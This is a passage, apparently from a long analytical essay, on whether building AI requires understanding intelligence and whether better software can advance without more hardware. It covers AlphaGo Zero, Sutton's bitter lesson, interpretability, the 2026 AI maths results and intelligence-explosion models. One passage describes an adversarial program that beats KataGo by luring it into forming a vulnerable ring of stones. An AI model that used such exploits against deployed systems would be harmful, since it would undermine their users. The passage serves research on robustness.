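where *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is how many times the search has already tried it, and *T* is the number of tries for all moves together. Suppose that *T* is 100. The search has tried move A 79 times with an average of 0.55, and the policy network gave it a probability of 0.5, so its total is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.61. Move B has had 19 tries, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.65. The search looks at B next, even though A seems better, because B has had less attention than a move of its promise deserves. Moves that the network considers silly get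 almost no tries, so the program escapes most of the combinatorial explosion.

AlphaGo's designers built some knowledge of Go into its inputs, such as how many empty points lay next to each group of stones. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, received only the positions of the stones and the rules, and started with random weights. It played against itself, and after each game it adjusted a single network to predict both the winner and the moves that its search had favored. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so imitating the search improved the network, which in turn improved the next search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee, running on 4 of Google's AI chips against the older version's 48.

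The smaller machine won, so the improvement came from the program. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 97 percent. Search added even more, raising the fully trained network's rating from 3,055, when it played its first choice, to 5,185. Go therefore supports the programming claim quite well, although the training took more computing than anyone could have afforded in 2007.

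It counts much more strongly against McCarthy's version of the understanding claim. Nobody wrote the routine that divides a position into parts. AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. The saving in computation was smaller, because running a neural network on a position takes far more computation than Stockfish's evaluation did. McCarthy had predicted that chess programs would need much less search once people understood the mechanisms better, but the search shrank without that understanding coming first.

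Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the network learned his mechanism for itself. In 2022 they trained a program to exploit KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaZero's approach. Their program won over 97 percent of its games against strong versions of KataGo, although it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo usually didn't react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15.

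A competent human player would see that the ring was one group and that it was in danger, which is the kind of analysis McCarthy had described. KataGo's developers trained later versions against the attack, but researchers found new attacks that worked. The developers did not need to understand how people see the board to build a program that could surpass every human champion, but they also had no way of knowing where it would fail.

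### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that Go was typical. Sutton thought the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He called the lesson bitter because researchers keep preferring methods based on their own knowledge.

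His first case is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game's structure, and were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov in 1997. They objected that brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, and about 20 years later search and self-play made that effort irrelevant.

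A US defence agency ran a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants wrote programs based on what they knew about words, the basic sounds of speech and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a series of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. These statistical programs did more computation and won. Neural networks later used even less human knowledge and even more computation, and performed far better. Computer vision made the same shift, from programs that searched for edges and cylinders to networks that learn what to look for.

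Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during the few years a research project lasts, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve the results. Over a slightly longer period, computing gets much cheaper, and programs that can use the extra power overtake those that depend on human knowledge, which tends to complicate a program and make the power harder to use. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation is added. Because the world is endlessly complicated, he advised researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or other people, and to build in only methods that let a program discover such ideas itself.

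Sutton's essay compares two kinds of software, though people sometimes cite it in favour of the hardware claim. Search and learning are programs, and somebody had to invent tree search, hidden Markov models and the training of deep networks. Sutton claims that the better program is the one that gains more from a bigger machine, as the Transformer did in the comparison with the LSTM, but he doesn't say that a bigger machine is enough.

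The essay does contradict the idea that builders must understand the contents of human thought. Deutsch partly agrees with the essay, because he also thinks a mind has to discover things for itself and can't just be given knowledge. He and Sutton disagree about how a mind makes discoveries, because Sutton's field trains programs with rewards.

Four fields are a small sample, and Sutton picked them. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to his principles. That study examined what researchers wrote, so it shows that the field moved toward Sutton's principles but not that the move was justified.

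### Where the human ingenuity went

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people hadn't stopped putting their intelligence into AI systems and had only moved it elsewhere. His best example was the convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images at the time. Its designers knew that a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left, so they made the network apply the same small filter at every point of the picture. A three-by-three-pixel filter needs nine weights. If every pixel of a 200-by-200 image instead had its own connection to each of 40,000 outputs, the network would need 1.6 billion weights and would have to learn separately what a cat's ear looks like in every position.

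Brooks also thought that leaving knowledge out did harm. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but the networks of the time hadn't learned to allow for lighting, and one mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would also have to collect and label enough pictures to teach them this. He objected to how much power and data the networks needed. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with the brain's 20, and a network needed millions of examples to learn what a child could learn from a handful. He added that chips were no longer improving as fast as Sutton's argument assumed.

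Sutton's view soon gained support from work on images. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a Transformer on images, leaving out most of the built-in knowledge about position. With about a million training images it did slightly worse than convolutional networks, but with 300 million it did better. The designers' knowledge had substituted for a large amount of data, so a company with enough data could do without it.

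Brooks was still right that successful systems have all needed a lot of human ingenuity. But knowing that cats can move to the left in a picture, or what step size to use in training, is knowledge about pictures and networks, not a theory of intelligence. His reply therefore supports the programming claim but gives little support to the understanding claim.

In 2025 Sutton surprised many of his admirers by criticising large language models, which they considered the best example of his bitter lesson. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models use massive computation but also rely on a lot of human knowledge, in the form of text people have written. They learn what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as the bitter lesson predicts for methods that rely on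 human knowledge. By then companies were already training their models on tasks with checkable answers, though mostly before release and not while customers used them.

### Evolution as a builder

Evolution produced human minds without anyone understanding intelligence, so a general intelligence can arise without a theory of it. Deutsch accepts this. He told Sana that creativity probably evolved because it helped our ancestors copy each other's more complicated behaviour, and that for hundreds of thousands of years they hardly ever used it to improve things such as campfires.

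The claim that building intelligence requires understanding it is about what people can build, though, and people can't run as many trials as evolution did. Cotra's evolution anchor, the highest of her anchors, equals 10^14 training runs of 10^27 FLOP each, and it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

Engineers also have advantages over natural selection. A clever animal may die of an infection before it has offspring, while an engineer can keep the cleverest program every time. Programmers have tried this with genetic programming, in which, as McCarthy described it, a computer mates random programs and selects the fittest over millions of generations. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch doubted that such experiments had created any knowledge, because the programmer may have supplied the important ideas by choosing the language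 and the test of fitness.

Modern training is less wasteful than mutation and selection. Finding out by trial how a small change to each of a billion weights affects the error would require changing them one at a time and running the network a billion times. Backpropagation uses calculus to work backwards from the error, and finds all billion effects with about as much computation as three runs. Its inventors needed to understand derivatives, but not what the finished network would do with its weights. People can therefore search for programs they don't understand with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution would need. It is still unknown whether that is efficient enough to reach general intelligence.

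### What researchers can explain now

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the idea of AI as the claim that intelligence can be "made, not grown". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said almost the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that companies grow AI models instead of crafting them, because engineers understand the process that sets the weights but not how the resulting weights produce the behaviour. Although his company makes such models, Amodei largely agreed in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

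Engineers can predict some things about a model before they train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It was less successful at forecasting particular abilities. On one test of reasoning, bigger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 unexpectedly did very well.

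Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan also proposed a theory in 2020 of why prediction error falls so smoothly. They suggested that a network divides the space of possible examples into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. If the examples vary in *d* independent ways, a network with *N* weights can make the regions about *N*^(−1/*d*) wide. The error of a straight-line approximation shrinks with the square of the width, and the squared error shrinks with the fourth power, so the loss should fall as *N*^(−4/*d*). Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would then mean that text varies in about 12 independent ways. But Kaplan's earlier exponent of 0.076 would mean about 53, so the theory can't predict the exponent without a separate measurement of *d*.

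Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it can use most often. If the usefulness of the *k*-th skill is proportional to *k*^(−1−*b*), then the error left after learning *n* skills is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*b*). With *b* at 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves the error. The theory about regions gives the same kind of curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone which theory is right, if either is.

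Explaining how a network works inside is the job of interpretability research. The most complete explanations are of very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart one that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It represented each number *a* as an angle *wa* on a circle and combined the angles using facts from trigonometry such as

*cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

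Nobody had suggested this method. The researchers found it in the weights afterwards, and confirmed it by checking that the network failed without the parts that carried out the method and still worked without the others.

Large models are harder to understand. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of its internal features estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another computed that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and together these gave 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the 1, as taught in school. The team said that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei wrote that his researchers had identified more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might have a billion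 or more.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to teach people some of what a network has learned. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a report on a new book about AI in science, Kim picked out several AlphaZero concepts that were new to human players and checked that a weaker network could learn them. Chess grandmasters then studied positions from games in which AlphaZero had used these concepts. They got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts. In all these cases the network came first and the explanation later, but the understanding claim requires the opposite order.

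McCarthy wrote in 2007 that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation we want to call intelligent. There are formal candidates for a general theory, such as AIXI, but engineers can't work out what to build from any of them, so Deutsch's complaint is still fair on this point.

### Do the mathematical results of 2026 count against Deutsch?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said then that these problems "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with some quantity becoming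 infinite in a finite time.

Unidivers' *Navier–Stokes* reports that about 10,000 copies of the system, called agents, worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. They constructed a flow in which a vortex shrinks, stretches and speeds up until it breaks down. A smooth outside force acts on the flow, so the result doesn't show that a fluid would do this on its own, but the official problem statement allows such a force.

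OpenAI also published a version of the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That makes a simple slip in the reasoning unlikely, though people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. In mid-September, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reported that peer review was still pending. Unidivers notes that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 11 September, and that its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

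It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the machine. Daily Maverick traces the approach to two Spanish mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who had published work on it but couldn't complete it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been developing it further using AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its system on their private sessions, and OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data.

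Other results don't depend on this dispute. The mathematician Daniel Litt is impressed that an AI system autonomously solved the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*). He still finds models weak at building theories and choosing the right questions. 72news.ru reports that in mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, but a brief news item is weak evidence for such a major result.

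Even if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, Deutsch could reply that people chose the problem, defined what would count as a solution and supplied a program that checks it, so the agents were playing a game with a well-defined objective. He could add that a proof isn't an explanation. He told Sana that he can prove, line by line, that Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, works, but has no intuition of why it does. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) similarly argue in *After Math* that an answer certified by a computer doesn't really solve a mathematical problem until people have a proof they can understand and use.

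This distinction is important for mathematicians, but it is a weak defence of "no progress whatever". To find a proof that people had failed to find for decades, the agents presumably had to propose many constructions and discard those that failed, which looks a lot like conjecture and criticism with a fixed goal. A commenter on *Creative blocks*, a forum discussion of Deutsch's essay, had argued that creativity must involve some form of search, because there is no other way to find an unprecedented solution. Deutsch needs to explain what his process adds to such a search. "Choosing the goal" may be part of the answer, but by his own account nobody has the full theory.

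The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticises people who dismiss each AI achievement after it happens. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated an AI solution to one of the Clay problems as a reason to panic. Part of this criticism does not apply to Deutsch, who accepted in advance a test that no model has passed. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would show general intelligence.

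But accepting the test is hard to reconcile with Deutsch telling Sana that he would look for progress in a theory, not in a machine. If a language model could pass, a company could build a general intelligence by methods he considers hopeless, without anyone having written the paper he is waiting for. The strong understanding claim is then a prediction that no such model will pass, and it could turn out to be false.

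Hassabis proposes a test that people could run sooner, called the Einstein test. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, asks whether a model given only the evidence that Einstein had could rediscover relativity. The article's answer for today's models is "Probably not", and it suggests that a piece of the algorithm is missing. If that is correct, the programming claim still holds in 2026. If a model passed and its builders still couldn't explain how it worked, that would be very strong evidence against Deutsch. A failure would be less informative, because it could mean that the builders lacked a theory of intelligence, or only that they hadn't yet hit on the right program.

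## Whether better software can be found without more hardware

If intelligence is mainly a matter of software, researchers should be able to keep improving AI with a fixed amount of hardware. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, because AI companies' compute has grown as their models have improved. Economists and AI researchers have instead tried to answer the question using models of how research progresses.

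The test is about finding a program, which may take far more hardware than running it. A company that stopped buying chips now would still own enormous data centres, so its success wouldn't show that a small computer would have been enough.

AI companies need hardware to train the models they release, to run experiments that show which methods are worth using, and to run the AI models that increasingly write their code. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. They found no public figures for what companies spend on running AI models as researchers, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

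### How much compute have discoveries needed?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods that the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model trained for the original paper, including those trained only for comparison.

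The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single B200 running at full speed could do that in under six hours, and training GPT-3 took about 7,500 times as much. Some methods need a big machine but little calculation. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many processors, took a negligible amount of calculation but used hardware nearly 600 times as fast as the Transformer's. A quarter of the 36 methods took negligible calculation. Many such methods only compute the same result faster, so testing them doesn't require training a whole model to check that it still learns.

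Barnett then asked which methods people could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips.

However, the compute used for each discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that took almost no calculation. If that continued, a typical discovery in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, or 25,000 times as much as the Transformer did. Researchers may not have needed all of this extra compute, since people with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments.

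Barnett's totals leave out failed ideas, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. They also leave out much of the later testing at large scale, which a company may want before it risks an expensive training run on a new method. Half of the methods don't necessarily account for half of the progress, since the Transformer mattered far more than most later refinements. The Transformer could have been invented under either cap, but a permanent cap would have kept its advantage small.

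### When software research pays for itself

If AI models could do all AI research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better software. Whether this process speeds up depends on the return on research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

With a return of 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient, so the chips can run four times as many researchers. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If the first doubling took a year, the next ones take six months, three months and so on. With a return of 0.5, the chips run only 1.4 times as many researchers after each doubling, so progress continues but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if the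 return is above 1, and people in this debate call that a software intelligence explosion.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a case for such an explosion in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and put the return between 1 and 4, almost all of which implies acceleration. They compared how quickly software had improved in several fields with how quickly the research effort had grown. Tadepalli also lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

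But researchers in these fields were also getting more compute. If some of the improvement came from running more and larger experiments, adding researchers without adding compute would achieve less than these returns suggest.

### Can extra researchers replace experiments?

Suppose a laboratory's research staff grows 100-fold while its computers stay the same. If every idea needs a test and the computers are already busy, the new staff can only wait. Economists would call researchers and compute complements in this case. If the new staff can skip unpromising tests, or learn as much from smaller ones, their labour substitutes for compute.

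The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a laboratory lies between these extremes. If researchers and compute have equal weight, research output is

*(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here *K* is compute and *L* is labour. Both start at 1, and then *L* rises to 100. (For σ of 0 or 1, the table uses the value that the formula approaches.)

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
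|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of machines puts a ceiling on research output, however many AI researchers the company runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do the same research for the least money should increase its compute per employee by σ percent. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour is a good substitute for compute.

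They then assumed that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's newest model, so a company with ten times the compute and models ten times as large could run no more experiments than before. With this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

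Both answers come from the same spending data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when the cheaper input is a good substitute for labor. But models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do when the price rises on something they can't replace.

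The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no yearly record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, it would be nine times training compute. Fixing this ratio also fixed the number of full-size experiments a company could run each year, even though their second estimate is about how companies choose that number. When they calculated the price of compute differently as a check, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

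The best assumption may lie between the two. Small experiments can be very informative, as OpenAI showed when it forecast GPT-4's prediction error from much smaller models. But a method whose advantage grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small test. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth the size of the newest model, they can run a thousand times as many as they could at full size. On fixed hardware, though, that number won't grow unless they keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

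### Automating more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The calculation of returns assumes that AI researchers are interchangeable, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insights if it ran much faster.

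Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute does on those tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute would raise research output only about sixfold under Tadepalli's main value for σ between tasks, 0.61, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI can do nearly every task, but the chips can run only as many AI researchers as there are human ones, output could at most double. Progress can keep accelerating on fixed machines only if capability and efficiency both have returns above 1.

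Tadepalli estimated the return on efficiency by comparing the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The simulated results vary widely, with 95 percent falling between 0.45 and 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, then fitted a curve to tasks that people had been timed doing. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates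 about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Tadepalli then subtracted the improvement that came from more training compute and estimated the return on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli used a computer to draw 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, only the return for capability was above 1, so the cost of running AI researchers was the more common obstacle. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

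The estimated return of 3.45 for capability is also uncertain, because the curve was fitted to only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. Fitting it to the 27 tasks that took more than one hour, with nothing else changed, would lower the return to about 1.4.

A more basic limitation is that Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they would need to test ideas and train new AI systems. The results therefore show when AI labour could take over from human labour, but not whether a shortage of that other compute would stop progress anyway.

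### Is the present feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback is probably too weak so far. They measured AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the common scale of Ho and colleagues. Ten times as much compute adds about 15 points, and they assumed that a tenfold gain in software efficiency does the same. They also assumed a return on research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They calculated that progress would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by about 15 percent.

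Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the earlier model had not helped them at all, their productivity would have risen about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have taken roughly a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they think each point is becoming more valuable, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

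METR's work on NanoGPT, a small language model, gives a more direct example of weak feedback. AI agents trying to speed up its training found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while the returns on paying people fell much more slowly. This was a single run on one narrow problem, but it suggests that AI agents doing research may use up the easy discoveries quickly, even when they have enough compute to keep trying.

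Software can also outgrow the machines. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula,

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

where *A* is the quality of the software, *T* is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

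Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a laboratory still using LSTMs on a 2023 budget could train models several hundred times more efficiently by switching to Transformers, without buying more chips. Further gains without more hardware depend on how many more such inventions would work at the scale companies have already reached.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large machines because they expected to get larger ones. If their hardware were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that use it better, as university groups already do to some extent. This seems plausible, but nobody knows whether such methods would improve as quickly.

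### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Companies are more likely to face slower growth in compute than a freeze. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory can buy chips in about half a year, but that a new advanced chip factory takes four or five years to build. As companies spend more, the slower parts of the supply chain begin to limit how quickly they can add compute.

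Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that software progress depends on compute for experiments and that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of it. Under their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, the time horizon's percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

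They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than on the trend. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), was less pessimistic, predicting that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

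Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their model using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same method for models of different sizes. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, though less steadily for the largest models. This supports their assumption about training, but it doesn't show whether researchers could make up for running fewer experiments. Their model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so the delays it predicts are not evidence against one.

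A post on the forum LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimated that cutting all of a company's research compute tenfold would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. A tenfold slowdown would mean that better software couldn't make up for any of the lost hardware. The estimate depends partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments matter.

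### How the inputs change the answer

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth combines four measurements, and the highest is 13 times the lowest. The table shows the return each would give by itself. The last column also counts compute for experiments as a research input, which makes total inputs grow faster and lowers every return.

| What the measurement covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return counting staff only | Return counting experiments too |
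|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Compute for training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Compute for training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The first row measures the right kind of efficiency for Tadepalli's model, but it comes from a few open models over a short period. The last row excludes gains that came from increasing compute, which seems appropriate for a fixed stock of machines. But it also excludes the benefit of inventing something like the Transformer for machines that are already large, so it is probably too low.

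Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is just as sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, while research inputs still triple, the return on research rises from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15 percent a point to about 7 percent, so the reported 9 percent would exceed it.

These models can show what has to be true for progress to continue on fixed hardware. For example, automating all research would not be enough if the return stayed below 1, and even many cheap AI researchers would eventually stall if they needed full-size experiments. But the models' inputs are too uncertain to predict whether a company's progress would speed up or slow down if it stopped buying chips.

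To test whether better software can be found without more hardware, Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. AI systems could supply the labour more cheaply than people. If teams with more researchers but no extra compute kept finding better methods, that would be good evidence that software can advance without more hardware.

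## What researchers believe about scaling, and how their forecasts have fared

No company has yet run such an experiment, so people who want to know how far scaling will take AI often ask researchers. They most often quote the finding that 76 percent of researchers doubt scaling will produce general intelligence.

### The question behind the 76 percent

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents to a survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, collected the 475 responses for a report, led by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19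 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth of the total were students.

Respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share who answered the questions on general intelligence was within that range, the 76 percent would be between about 110 and 200 people. AAAI warns that people who chose a theme may not be typical.

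The question also doesn't measure belief in the hardware claim, because "current approaches" are software and "scaling up" normally includes more training data as well as more compute. People who answered "likely" were therefore endorsing today's methods with more data and compute. Those who answered "unlikely" may have thought the methods were wrong, or just expected the training text or electricity to run out.

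Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the survey question as being about large language models. The question actually covered every current approach, so the answers probably understate doubts about language models alone. A respondent who had given up on language models but expected robots to succeed by trial and error could have answered "likely".

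AAAI also asked a question that bears more directly on the programming claim: what percentage of symbolic techniques would an AI system need to reason as well as a person? Symbolic programs, such as SAT solvers, apply written procedures to explicitly represented facts and rules. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half. It is unclear what the percentage refers to, though. In AlphaGo Zero, the neural network did most of the calculation, but the hand-written tree search added over 2,000 Elo points, so one could call the program mostly neural or half symbolic.

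### Why some researchers expect scaling to fall short

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a member of the AAAI panel, told Live Science that current approaches "all involve training large feedforward circuits". In a feedforward circuit, numbers pass once through a fixed series of layers. To find all the stones in a group on a Go board, a program with a short loop can start with one stone, add every touching stone of the same colour, and repeat until none are left. This works for a group of any size. A feedforward circuit can't repeat a step, so it needs enough layers for the longest possible chain, and training has to get all of them right. Russell thinks circuits therefore become enormous and still have gaps, and he cited human victories over "superhuman" Go programs as an example.

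This is a version of the programming claim. It applies less well to reasoning models because each token they write becomes part of their next input. The circuit runs thousands of times and can use its earlier results, which gives it a kind of loop.

According to TechSpot, Russell also complained that companies had invested in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. This suggests he may think scaling can't succeed without that understanding, although he could regret the lack of it without believing so.

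Ilya Sutskever's doubts attracted more attention because he had done much to popularize scaling. He co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the neural network boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the second period, companies knew that adding data and compute to the same recipe would produce a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

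If companies increased training compute fourfold a year, a 100-fold increase would take a little over three years. Based on the average for the Llama families, that increase would raise capability by 0.78 units, about as much as the best models gained in 17 months from all causes combined. The gain would be substantial, but it is consistent with Sutskever's view that scale alone would not transform everything.

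His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students who both do very well at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find.

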